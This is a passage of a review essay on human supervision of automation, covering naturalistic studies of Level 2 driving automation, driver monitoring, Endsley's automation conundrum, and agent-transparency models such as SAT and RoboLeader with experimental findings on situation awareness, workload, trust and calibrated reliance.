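The best large study of ordinary driving, *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018), is more reassuring. The researchers conducted it for the US road safety agency, lending instrumented cars to 120 people for four weeks each. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed while the driver supervises. The participants drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with both features on.

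The drivers did other things while driving, but using the features did not affect this. They responded well to the car's requests to intervene, none of which was associated with a crash or near-crash. A smaller study of longer drives had similar results.

The researchers recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes in 216,585 miles of driving, and found no statistical relationship between these events and the use of automation. But that is only about one event every 3,050 miles. At that rate, there would be about 23 in the miles driven with both features on, few enough that chance could easily hide a difference of a third. Drivers also chose when to use the features, so the automated miles may have been on easier roads.

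Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. Partial automation made no significant difference to mental workload, but people were more likely to look away from the road and to do things unrelated to driving.

The pooled result is probably the better guide to attention because it covers many cars and methods, although it includes simulator studies, where looking away is harmless. Participants in the federal study borrowed their cars for only four weeks and knew researchers were recording them, so they may have behaved more carefully than owners who had used the same features for years.

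Vasta and Biondi's results support the part of Endsley's model that links automation to attention. They provide less evidence on whether drivers recover more slowly, because the review excluded studies of takeovers alone. The workload result also weakens the usual case for automation, because if supervising a car takes as much mental work as driving it, automation does not free drivers to monitor it better.

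Interviews with owners help explain how they use their attention. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed interviews, averaging 78 minutes, with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and of Full Self-Driving Beta, an early version of its system for city streets and highways. They asked whether the cars behaved as drivers expected, and whether drivers understood the system and accepted responsibility for supervising it.

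Both conditions sometimes failed. The cars fell short of expectations in bad weather or on poor roads. Responsibility was less clear when drivers followed safety instructions inconsistently, and its clarity also varied with their confidence and with which of the two systems they used. Tesla had warned users of the Beta system that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", but the warning evidently wasn't enough to make drivers supervise it consistently.

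Some of these drivers said that Autopilot made them more aware. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, the earlier report on the interviews, one described watching other drivers and lanes in more detail than when driving manually. Another spent much of the time counting nearby drivers who were using phones. These accounts fit the swings in awareness that Endsley recorded better than a simple loss of awareness. But a driver who watches neighbouring cars this closely may know little about what their own car is about to do. The researchers also recruited participants mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, who may think unusually well of the system.

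### Checking that the driver is watching

Car makers have tried to reduce inattention by monitoring the driver. Early Autopilot detected hands on the steering wheel. Before the 2016 crash that killed the Tesla driver Joshua Brown, the car detected his hands for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute journey, according to the NTSB. A driver with a hand on the wheel may not be looking at the road, so a camera that follows the eyes is a better monitor, though it can't show whether the driver understands what is happening.

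*Is partially automated driving a bad idea* concluded from video recorded in a Tesla Model S on real roads that the car did not properly support drivers in their monitoring role. It is also unclear whether attention safeguards keep working once drivers are used to them. Because so little was known about their effect on behaviour over time, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) followed 14 people new to partial automation for a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3.

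Driver monitoring could help researchers find the cause of the conundrum. Suppose it kept drivers' eyes on the road equally well in a reliable car and an unreliable one. If drivers of the reliable car still recovered more slowly, inattention could not be the whole explanation, and passive processing would be a likelier cause.

Two studies from 2026 looked at what else might help. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested displays for silent failures, in which the car gives no warning that something is wrong. Its results fit the idea that the displays helped drivers take over by improving their awareness, as Endsley's model predicts, but combining two of the displays reduced awareness. Higher awareness also went with a drop in alpha waves at the back of the head. If that holds on real roads, adaptive automation could use alpha waves to track awareness, whereas the older brain-wave index measured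 only engagement.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) recommends making it effortless for drivers to intervene, using touch, sight and sound to show what the car is about to do, and making clear who has authority. The first recommendation matters because noticing a problem does little good if the driver then has to fight the steering.

Time limits what any of these measures can do. The NASA psychologist Steve Casner said in Scientific American that a driver has one second to react when something appears in front of the car. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite research in which people often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels almost half a mile in that time.

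### Automation that needs no overseer

As Endsley states it, the conundrum applies only while people still have to oversee the system, so engineers could escape it by making automation good enough to work alone. The fighter's ground collision system already needs nobody to supervise its brief recovery, and Waymo's taxis carry passengers with no one in the driver's seat.

When Endsley gave her talk in 2018, she thought cars were far from that point. Test drivers in California took over from Waymo's cars about once every 5,600 miles in 2017, while human drivers crashed about once every 490,000 miles. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because a test driver may take over as a precaution when no crash would have followed. The gap had also narrowed quickly, since test drivers were taking over about once every 1,244 miles in 2015.

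Private owners, however, can't tell from their own trips whether their car has reached that standard. After *n* miles without a dangerous error, the error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n* per mile, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ten thousand miles without one can't rule out an error every 3,300 miles. To show by this method that a car crashes no more often than the human drivers in Endsley's figures, an owner would need almost 1.5 million miles without a crash, which would take more than 120 years at 12,000 miles a year. A company with thousands of cars can collect the evidence much faster.

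Carscoops reports that a driver named Krikorian gradually became comfortable using Tesla's supervised Full Self-Driving on residential streets after months of uneventful trips. Then, on a drive with his children, the system made a turn, the steering wheel jerked, and the car hit a concrete wall within seconds. Everyone walked away. His months of good experience were evidence that the system usually worked, but far too little to show that he could stop supervising it.

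Removing the driver may also move oversight elsewhere. Saghafian and colleagues found that people who supervise ships from a control room on shore have more difficulty forming an accurate picture of the situation than people on board. A vehicle that can stop safely and request help gives a remote operator time to work out what is wrong, but the automation conundrum still applies if the vehicle relies on that operator to notice its mistakes.

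## From automation transparency to agent transparency, 2003 to 2023

Endsley, Bolté and Jones also called for transparency in their 2003 handbook. The National Academies quote their definition, "the understandability and predictability of the system". Understandability corresponds to level 2 (comprehension) of situation awareness and predictability to level 3 (projection), applied to the automation itself. A conspicuous mode label, such as HOLD at San Francisco, guarantees only level 1 (perception).

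*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019) describes transparency as the long-held principle that people should be able to directly observe what automation is for and what it is doing. Woods's group had asked for much the same thing under the name observability. Interest in transparency grew as researchers turned to agents, which are programs or robots that choose their own actions to pursue a goal. A pilot who sets an autopilot to hold 10,000 feet already knows its goal, but someone supervising a robot that picks its own route may not know where it is going or why. The designer therefore has to show the supervisor more information.

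The word "transparency" has several other meanings. For example, a company can be transparent about its training data without telling operators what the system will do next. At a 2019 National Academies panel, Robert Hoffman of the Florida Institute of Human and Machine Cognition also objected to the metaphor, because people look through a transparent object. He preferred "apparency", but the term did not catch on.

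### Lyons's list for robots

Earlier studies had mostly treated transparency as one kind of information, such as a reliability figure or an explanation of odd behaviour. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, argued that this was too narrow for robots with more autonomy. Lyons, a psychologist at the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, listed four things a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings:

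- Intent: what the robot is for, and the general rules it follows, including whether it would ever override a human order.
- Task: its current goal, its progress, what it can do and any errors it has made.
- Analysis: the principles and data it uses to make decisions.
- Environment: the terrain, weather, threats and time limits, and how they affect its performance.

Suppose a rescue robot hovers over one spot for several minutes. If the display shows that it is checking victims for signs of life, the operator can leave it alone. If the display shows that it should be returning to base, the operator knows something is wrong. Information about the robot's analysis also helps. An operator who knows that the robot locates emergencies partly from ground sensors, and then hears that someone has tampered with those sensors, can steer it by hand.

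Lyons also wanted the robot to show what information it had about the people it worked with. A teamwork model would show the current level of autonomy and who was responsible for which tasks. Another model would cover the operator's state, so that the robot could offer to do more if it detected overload, or take control if the operator was dangerously tired. This is adaptive automation with a physiological trigger, and it has the same drawbacks as other adaptive automation.

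The list helps designers check whether they have forgotten something, but it helps less when the screen has room for only three items. Lyons warned that too much information could confuse people, and suggested teaching some of it in training, especially the robot's purpose and how it analyses data.

### Three levels of disclosure

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), Jessie Chen, a research psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, and her co-authors defined transparency as how well an interface lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model, known as SAT, organizes this information into three levels taken from Endsley's theory. They also drew on a way of programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, and on John Lee's advice to show an automated system's purpose, process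 and performance.

| Level | Endsley: what the person knows about the situation | SAT: what the agent discloses about itself | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives what matters | Its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | A proposed action concerns the future, so it also helps the person project |
| 2 | Understands what it means | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | The agent may have misread the situation |
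| 3 | Projects what will happen next | Its predictions, the chance of success and the uncertainty | The prediction leaves out anything the agent does not model |

An agent could disclose everything in the third column without making its operator aware of it, so a designer who has provided all three levels still has to test what operators know.

As Chen and colleagues read Endsley, each level of awareness builds on the one before, whereas a display can include some levels of disclosure and leave out others. They thought an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action (level 1) and its predicted outcome (level 3).

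### A route for a convoy

An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes to a person guiding a convoy of robotic vehicles. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, report that one version gave reasons such as "Dense Fog ahead". The example below uses the fog from this study, but its other details are invented.

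At noon, a convoy is 40 kilometres from its base by the valley road and has to arrive by 1:30. According to a weather report, dense fog covers half of that road. The convoy travels at 40 kilometres per hour in clear air and 15 in fog, so the clear half would take 30 minutes and the foggy half 80, and the convoy would arrive at 1:50. The ridge road is clear but 50 kilometres long, so the convoy would take 75 minutes and arrive at 1:15. The agent proposes the ridge road.

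At level 1, the display shows the goal of arriving by 1:30 and draws the ridge road on a map. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype that draws a proposed path as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator confirms the path.

Level 2 adds the reason, fog, and the constraints the agent considered: the deadline and the convoy's speed and fuel. The fuel could appear as a row of blocks with a red line marking the reserve, so that the operator could see at a glance that the longer road does not use up the reserve.

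Level 3 adds the two predicted arrival times and how certain they are. If the fog has lifted since the report, the valley road would take only an hour. The display might therefore show an arrival time between 1:00 and 1:50 for the valley road and a narrower range for the ridge road.

Chen and colleagues recommended that designers consider giving probabilities as ranges, because people misjudge probabilities, especially extreme ones. An increase in the chance of success from 95 to 99 percent looks small, but it cuts the chance of failure from one in 20 to one in 100. For military work, they advised showing the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of losses. But if the description affects the choice, a designer who picks the description is steering the operator's decision, which Endsley's principles are meant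 to avoid.

Now suppose that headquarters radios the operator about a likely ambush on the ridge road, but the report does not reach the agent. In Endsley's terms, the operator hears the report (level 1), understands that the proposed route is dangerous (level 2) and foresees that the convoy will reach the ambush in about half an hour (level 3). None of this comes from the agent's display. The agent's level 2 disclosure still helps, because it lists time, speed and fuel as constraints but no threats. An operator who saw only the route and the arrival time might assume that the agent had already allowed for the ambush. Leaving out the reasons in an emergency therefore saves time but makes such omissions harder to catch.

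Operators do not always need to know an agent's reasons, however. The introduction to the 2019 National Academies panel mentions successful systems whose algorithms were opaque but which gave users enough context to judge the solution themselves. An operator who could see both roads, the fog and the ambush on one map could reject the ridge road without knowing how the agent had chosen it.

### Where uncertainty belongs

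RoboLeader's most detailed messages gave the age of the weather report along with the agent's reasons. For example, "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour" meant that the report was an hour old, but it could also be read as saying that the fog was an hour away or would last an hour. The SAT model puts uncertainty in level 3, with the agent's predictions, but the age of the report relates to uncertainty about the agent's data.

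Endsley and Jones had dealt with this more carefully in 2012, in a model that the National Academies adopted. It divides uncertainty into four kinds. In the convoy example, the operator may doubt the data (is the report still accurate?), the interpretation (is this fog thick enough to slow the convoy?), the projection (will it lift?) and the decision (will the ridge road get the convoy there in time?). These doubts call for different responses. A new weather report would settle doubts about the data, but it would not help if the agent had misjudged how fast the vehicles can drive in fog.

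### Communication in both directions

By 2018, Chen's group thought that one-way disclosure was not enough for agents that constantly revise their plans. In the extended model, the agent also shows how it understands the operator's tasks and the tasks the two share, an idea the group took partly from Lyons. The operator can in turn change the plan, question the reasoning or correct a prediction.

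If headquarters moved the convoy's deadline to 2:00, the operator could enter the new time. The valley road, which gets the convoy there at 1:50, would then meet the deadline, and the agent could withdraw the detour. The operator could also mark the ridge road as closed because of the ambush. In both cases the operator supplies a fact the agent lacked, which is a better use of human judgement than approving or rejecting a finished plan.

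The agent's goals, reasoning and predictions also affect each other. A new goal changes which constraints matter, which in turn changes the predicted outcome. If the convoy then falls behind the prediction, the agent plans again. So a route that the operator approved at 12:05 may no longer be the agent's plan at 12:20. Designers who adopt the extended model still have to decide which revisions need fresh approval, and how to keep the others from going unnoticed, as mode changes do in cockpits.

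Two-way communication also takes effort. At the 2019 panel, Chen said the main challenge was supporting it in real time without overwhelming the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues hoped it would reduce overload by letting operators specify what they needed, but a busy operator may not have time to ask. They suggested adding a chat box to one planning system, but noted that this would require either extensive operator training or software that reads ordinary language well, which was much harder to provide in 2018 than it is now.

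### Transparency and explainability

Meanwhile, computer scientists were working on explainability, which means giving people the reasons for a system's output. Early expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program, could do this by listing the rules they had applied. The National Academies judged that such lists improved trust and insight but often gave people more than they wanted or could follow. Some researchers call these lists "soliloquies". Systems based on machine learning are harder to explain because nobody wrote their rules.

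In *Explainable and Transparent AI*, slides for a conference talk, Endsley (2019) contrasted explainability with transparency. Explainability often looks backward, focuses on why a system did something, and is separate from the system's actions. Transparency is available in real time, is built into the operator's display, and covers everything the operator needs to know to work with the system. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) describes transparency as "current and prospective", and explainability as mainly retrospective and meant to build mental models.

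Endsley's slides use the Boeing 737 MAX 8 as an example. Its MCAS software could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and false readings from one sensor triggered it before two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The example shows two labels, "MCAS" and "AOA Disagree", which means that the sensors measuring the angle of the airflow do not match. Pilots could use the information in both labels while the nose was dropping. A full account of the software's logic would have helped them more in training than during the dive.

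Endsley's version of transparency is also broader than the SAT model's. Her *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) calls for displays that support awareness of the task, the agent, and the teamwork between agent and person. For the convoy, these displays would show the ambush, the agent's failure to consider it, and who has to approve the route. The ambush is outside what an agent can disclose about itself.

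Transparency and explainability are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The message "Dense Fog ahead" explains a recommendation, but it arrives before the operator has decided what to do. The National Academies treat such cases as explanations that come after the agent's decision but before anyone acts on it. For a designer, it probably matters more whether the operator can use the information in time than what it is called.

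Hoffman told the 2019 panel that most machine-generated explanations cover why a system made a decision, not how the system works. Users need to know how it works to form a mental model, so they have to piece that together from many separate cases. Endsley cites research in which the resulting models were highly inaccurate and hard to correct.

### What the National Academies put together

The National Academies' 2022 report combined the two lines of work. Its definition of transparency joins the phrase from the 2003 handbook to the one from the SAT model, and its list of what to display draws on Endsley, Chen, Lyons and others. These researchers largely agreed that a system should show what it is doing and its mode, goals, plans and progress. Endsley and Wickens added the raw data the system is using, so people can notice what it has left out. The list also includes the system's limits,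 how it might err, its confidence and the division of tasks.

The committee found the benefits of transparency apparent, but it could not say which information was most valuable in real time because the experiments had tested such different combinations. Its list is therefore, like Lyons's, too long to read in full during an emergency, even though an operator could probably use any item at some point.

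### Before, during or after the task

The report also describes a disagreement about when operators should get the information. Endsley argues for showing it in real time, particularly for systems that learn. An operator's mental model of such a system goes out of date as the system's behaviour changes, so the display has to make up for what the operator no longer knows. In her 2019 slides, Endsley mentions software that changes every month, week or even day, and concludes that designers "Can't just train once and be done".

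Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher, argued in 2021 that people in demanding military work are too busy to review what an AI system is doing. They would have to learn about it beforehand, in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards, in a debriefing.

An operator who reviews the reasons for every automated decision can quickly run out of time. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an operator supervises 12 vehicles and each makes a new decision every two minutes. That is six decisions a minute. If the operator needs eight seconds to read and consider the reasons for each, the reviews take 48 seconds of every minute. With 15 vehicles, they would take the whole minute. A better display might cut the eight seconds to four, but the operator would still run out of time at 30 vehicles.

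Miller is therefore probably right about detailed reasoning in fast work. But a briefing before the mission could not have included a weather report that came in later, and a debriefing would be too late to keep the convoy out of an ambush. Operators could learn the agent's purpose, usual priorities and known weaknesses in advance, as Lyons had suggested. The display could then focus on the current plan and anything unusual, such as old data or a situation near the agent's limits. The full reasoning could wait for the debriefing, where it would improve the operator's mental model for the next mission.

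That division depends on how fast the agent changes. If its software changes weekly and crews get a briefing before every mission, they can learn about the changes in time. If the agent learns during the mission, the briefing may become outdated, which makes Endsley's case for a real-time display much stronger. An operator who has no time to look at the display would not benefit from it, and might need fewer vehicles to supervise.

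The committee's opinion was closer to Endsley's. It expected decisions in fast-moving situations to depend mainly on real-time displays, and explanations to improve awareness in later situations. Endsley chaired the committee, so its opinion is not independent support for hers. The committee still left the dispute open. It asked for research on which information to give before, during and after different kinds of work, and on whether displays should present that information continuously, in sequence or on request.

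### What disclosure leaves undecided

Lyons and Chen's group developed the principle of transparency in much more detail than the 2003 handbook, but did not do the same for the principles for dividing the work. The SAT model specifies what an agent should disclose about its plan, regardless of whether the agent waits for consent or acts at once. The convoy's operator could see the route, the fog and the arrival time equally well in both cases, but if the agent acted at once, the vehicles might already be on the ridge road by the time the operator had read the display.

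Lyons came closer to this question, since his teamwork model shows who is responsible for each task and the current level of autonomy. He also thought operators should be able to switch between levels. But showing the division of work doesn't help a designer decide what it should be. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues note that the human is frequently the final authority, especially in military work. Their extended model lets the human intervene at any time, but it doesn't specify which decisions the agent should leave to the human.

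The requirements for showing the current mode similarly don't limit how many modes an agent has. A display could meet all of them for an agent with 30 modes, and the operator would still have to learn what each one does. Having fewer modes would leave less to disclose, but Lyons proposed robots that adjust their autonomy to the operator's state, which would add more.

In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley calls for transparency, meaningful roles that let people maintain their expertise, and control they can exercise in time.

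## What transparency does to awareness, workload, trust and reliance

Everything a designer adds to an agent's display takes time to read. An addition is useful only if operators then know more, can still keep up with their work, and follow the agent when it is right but not when it is wrong. Researchers have also measured whether transparency increases people's trust in an agent, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it.

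### Accepting good plans and catching bad ones

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had college students direct several kinds of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered another as its second choice. Students did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, they saw only the plans. The middle level added the agent's reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. The highest level added statements of uncertainty, such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

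The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions because it had not taken into account outside information, such as an intelligence report. The students were therefore in the same position as the convoy operator who hears about an ambush on the recommended road.

Bhaskara (2017) gives the rates for the two higher levels in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research agency. The figures for the lowest level can be calculated by subtraction.

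| What the student saw | Accepted the plan when it was right | Rejected the plan when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Adding reasons raised correct acceptance by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding uncertainty raised correct rejection by another 14 points and correct acceptance by 2, though the 2-point gain was not statistically significant. A student who accepted every recommendation would have been right in five of the eight missions. At these rates, students were right in about 5.5 missions with plans only, 6.4 with reasons added, and 6.9 with both reasons and uncertainty.

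Showing the agent's uncertainty probably helped most with bad plans because it gave people something specific to check. But each student saw only three bad plans at each level, so one lucky guess could change a student's rejection rate by 33 percentage points. The agent's supporting information was always accurate, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a convincing but false reason.

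Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different display. Their lowest level of transparency already included reasons, and they added predictions and uncertainty in separate steps. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that students again did best with the most information. Bhaskara cautioned that an early report of the study did not identify which differences were statistically significant.

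### What people know

Only one of the five studies in Bhaskara's review measured situation awareness. In that study, Selkowitz and colleagues simulated an infantry squad with a robotic mule that carried supplies and chose its own actions. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot. When the robot met an obstacle, the simulation paused and participants answered SAGAT-style questions about the robot's status, the reasons for its action and the likely results.

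Each person used four displays. The first showed only the robot's status, and the others added its main reason, then its predictions, then its uncertainty. People knew the robot's status equally well with all four. They understood the robot's reasons and foresaw the results better when the display included predictions than when it stopped at the reason. These effects were modest, accounting for about 6 or 7 percent of the variation in scores. Adding uncertainty brought no further gain, and people did not score significantly higher with the fullest display than with the barest one at any level of awareness.

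The questions were also about the robot, and the display contained many of the answers. A high score shows that people read and understood the display, which is necessary but not sufficient for awareness in Endsley's sense. Someone could know why the robot had stopped without knowing that an enemy was approaching from behind.

Some evidence comes from professionals. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected navigators' awareness and task performance but not their mental workload, and concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision. By contrast,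 the US Army's aeromedical laboratory found that awareness was best when people handed over tasks voluntarily and the display hid the automation's state.

### Workload and the time decisions take

People generally do not report more workload when an agent discloses more information. Mercado, Selkowitz and Wright, each with colleagues, measured workload with the same NASA questionnaire and found no significant difference. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin and colleagues, however, information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets but increased their workload and slowed their decisions.

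Decisions can also get slower without a change in workload ratings. Mercado's students took no longer to decide when they had more information. Students in the Stowers experiment did take longer, but they did not report a heavier workload, probably because they had enough time to read. An operator who has to make six decisions a minute would not have time for the same delay.

If decision time stays the same after a new panel is added, the information may be easy to use, or people may be ignoring the panel. Eye tracking would help to tell which.

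Sometimes transparency makes people faster. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, varied transparency and the risk attached to decisions. When the risk was higher, people checked the automated advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported more workload. Greater transparency led them to check the advice less and eliminated the extra time they took over high-risk decisions. It did not make their decisions more accurate or change their workload.

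Loft and colleagues counted this as a benefit because people checked less and were just as accurate. That is fair if the agent's explanation is sound, but reading an explanation that contains the same error as the advice can't replace checking. The officers of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem when they plotted their position using coordinates from the faulty receiver.

### Trust and calibrated reliance

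An operator's reliance is well calibrated if they accept the agent's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers can measure this only by recording decisions in both cases. A higher score on a trust questionnaire can accompany better reliance, worse reliance or no change.

In Mercado's experiment, trust in the agent's recommendations and correct reliance both increased with transparency. In Selkowitz's experiment, showing the agent's predictions raised trust, but adding its uncertainty did not raise it further. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports the same limit across two studies.

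An experiment by Wright and colleagues shows why higher trust can be misleading. RoboLeader, the convoy agent, suggested route changes with no reason, with a reason such as fog, or with the reason and the age of the report. Participants had information about their original route but none about the alternative. Those given only the reason wrongly accepted the fewest suggestions, but they also reported the least trust on a questionnaire. Adding the age of the report removed the benefit and raised trust, so a designer who relied on the questionnaire would have chosen one of the worse displays.

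In a second experiment, participants had information about both routes, and RoboLeader's reasons no longer helped everyone. People who said they were less prone to complacency did better than the others when RoboLeader gave reasons, but without reasons the two groups were equally complacent. Reasons seem most useful when people have few other ways to judge the advice.

An earlier study by Wright and colleagues also found that extra information did not always help. In one experiment, people planned routes for soldiers accompanied by a robot. They used less fuel when the display showed the reasons behind the suggested routes, but fuel use rose again when it also predicted each route's effect on supplies. People took longer at each checkpoint when the display included either kind of information.

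*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat et al., 2022) reports an online experiment with 180 people. Explanations that supported perception (level 1) improved performance, while those that supported comprehension (level 2) increased trust. Descriptive explanations had a more positive effect than prescriptive ones, which fits Endsley's preference for supporting awareness over supplying decisions.

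The National Academies cite research in which explanations created a risk of over-reliance even when they gave people no meaningful new information. They also cite an experiment in which trust and collaboration improved when an autonomous system displayed benevolent intentions, although such a display is no evidence that the system has accounted for conditions such as fog.

### Errors on the screen that people still miss

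The most detailed recent experiment is *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), in which 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An automated aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, graphs also showed how the aid had calculated each vehicle's scores.

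Students could see the aid's mistakes in these graphs. If the aid had overlooked rain on a vehicle's path, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. Some correct recommendations also contained a harmless mistake, so students who rejected every recommendation in which they found a mistake would have rejected some correct ones.

With the graphs, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster, and reported less workload and more trust. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong ones. The study timed only correct decisions, so it could not show whether students accepted wrong advice more quickly.

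Researchers separate two changes here, using the share of correct recommendations accepted (H) and the share of wrong recommendations accepted (F). The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is how well a person tells right from wrong advice, and a more negative bias means a stronger tendency to agree. Suppose the share of right advice a person accepts (H) rises from 80 to 88 percent, while the share of wrong advice they accept (F) stays at 40 percent. Sensitivity rises from 1.1 to 1.4, but bias moves from −0.29 to −0.46. With an aid that is right 75 percent of the time, correct decisions rise from 75 to 81 percent, entirely because the person accepts more good advice. That would be useful in a warehouse but of little value in a cockpit, where accepting wrong advice once can outweigh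 a hundred small improvements.

Other experiments with similar tasks also found that people agreed with the aid more. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people reject wrong advice less often. Mercado's students may have done better because the mistakes were easier to find. They had to notice that the agent's reasons left out something in a message, whereas the students with graphs had to compare symbols and numbers with a map.

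About half the students in the 2024 experiment were also told whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which meant 90 or 60 percent likely to be right. Knowing this did not improve their overall accuracy. When the aid was less confident, students rejected more of its wrong recommendations but also more of its right ones. The graphs helped them tell right from wrong recommendations at both levels of confidence, but did not change their tendency to reject more recommendations when the aid was less confident.

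Pilots had benefited from similar information in a 2006 icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter. But low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25 percent of the time, so a pilot who rejected all of it would be right 75 percent of the time. Someone who rejected all advice marked 60 percent would be wrong more often than right. Confidence information is therefore easy to use when low confidence means the advice is probably wrong, and much harder to use when it means the advice is probably right but needs checking.

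Gegoff and colleagues (2023) found a further limit to transparency when they told people how reliable an aid was before each set of missions. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but not from the more reliable one. The researchers suggested that people who expected the aid to be right had not examined the display closely enough. This is another example of the automation conundrum, because transparency didn't help when people had less reason to check the aid.

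### Why the results conflict

Reviews of these experiments reach different conclusions. Wickens and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 studies and, according to the National Academies, found significant support for using transparency to counter out-of-the-loop problems. Bhaskara's earlier review found that showing an agent's reasons seemed to improve performance, but more information did not reliably improve it further. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites later reviews, including Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft (2020) and van de Merwe and colleagues (2022), as evidence that transparency can improve how people use automation without increasing decision time or workload.

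Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* was less encouraging. It pooled ten studies and did not find enough evidence to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency could still have an effect. If some displays help a lot and others hurt slightly, the average effect will be uncertain, but a designer could still learn a lot from the successful displays.

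The studies differ greatly in what they call transparency, as these examples show:

| Experiment | Least information | Most information | Effect on catching wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Plans | Plans, reasons and uncertainty | Large improvement |
| Wright and colleagues, first convoy experiment | Notice of a route change | Reason and age of report | Improvement with the reason alone, lost when the age was added |
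| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | Weights given to each factor | Weights and full calculations | No significant change |

One team's lowest level of transparency can be close to another's middle level. Stowers's study started with reasons, so it had less room for improvement than a study that starts with plans alone.

Layout may matter as much as content. Mercado's display used text, a pie chart and altered vehicle symbols on the map, while Stowers's put most of the extra information in a separate area below the map. Only Stowers's display slowed people down. The two experiments also differed in content, so layout may not be the cause, but an operator who must look away from the map to read the reasons will probably take longer.

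The results seem clearer when the task stays the same. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that greater transparency sped up decisions but did not make them more accurate. When they combined these results with those of their earlier experiments on uncrewed vehicles, they found that transparency improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload. This is good evidence, but it covers only one kind of display in one kind of task.

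The type of automation may also matter. Skraaning and Jamieson tested transparency in a nuclear control-room simulator. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, they concluded that it could be a powerful remedy for hidden automation in the components of a complex system. A controller that adjusts a single valve would be an example. But they warned developers not to assume that the same holds for automation that acts as an agent. The benefits may be harder to obtain with agents because an agent's plan can involve several goals and trade-offs, which take longer to understand than the position of a valve.

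### Does transparency remove the cost of high automation?

In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) suggested that transparency might offer a "free lunch", letting operators keep the benefits of a high degree of automation without the usual harm when it fails.

Whether operators can keep their understanding without giving up some of the benefit of automation depends on why they lose it. If they lose it because they no longer do the work, the remedy is to automate less, which gives up some of that benefit. But if the problem is that they can't see what the automation is doing, a better display could restore their understanding without reducing routine performance. Endsley and Norman disagree over roughly this question.

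Wickens described an experiment by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. An aid recommended ways to keep aircraft apart, such as having one climb. It worked perfectly for several blocks of traffic, then recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of another. Half the participants had only the usual overhead radar view, while the other half also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes and the recommended manoeuvre.

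The side view improved routine performance a little and greatly reduced the harm from the first failure. Participants who had it also scored higher on SAGAT questions. The experiment provides stronger evidence about failures than most transparency experiments do, because the error came after a long run of good advice. In Mercado's experiment, by comparison, more than a third of the recommendations were wrong, so students had good reason to stay alert.

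But besides explaining the aid's reasoning, the side view gave controllers traffic information that the radar picture lacked, so it might have helped them almost as much without any automation. The result supports Endsley's broad version of transparency, which includes the situation itself, better than it supports disclosing the aid's reasons. Each group also had only about 24 people, with one first failure each, so one person's success or failure changed a group's result by about four percentage points.

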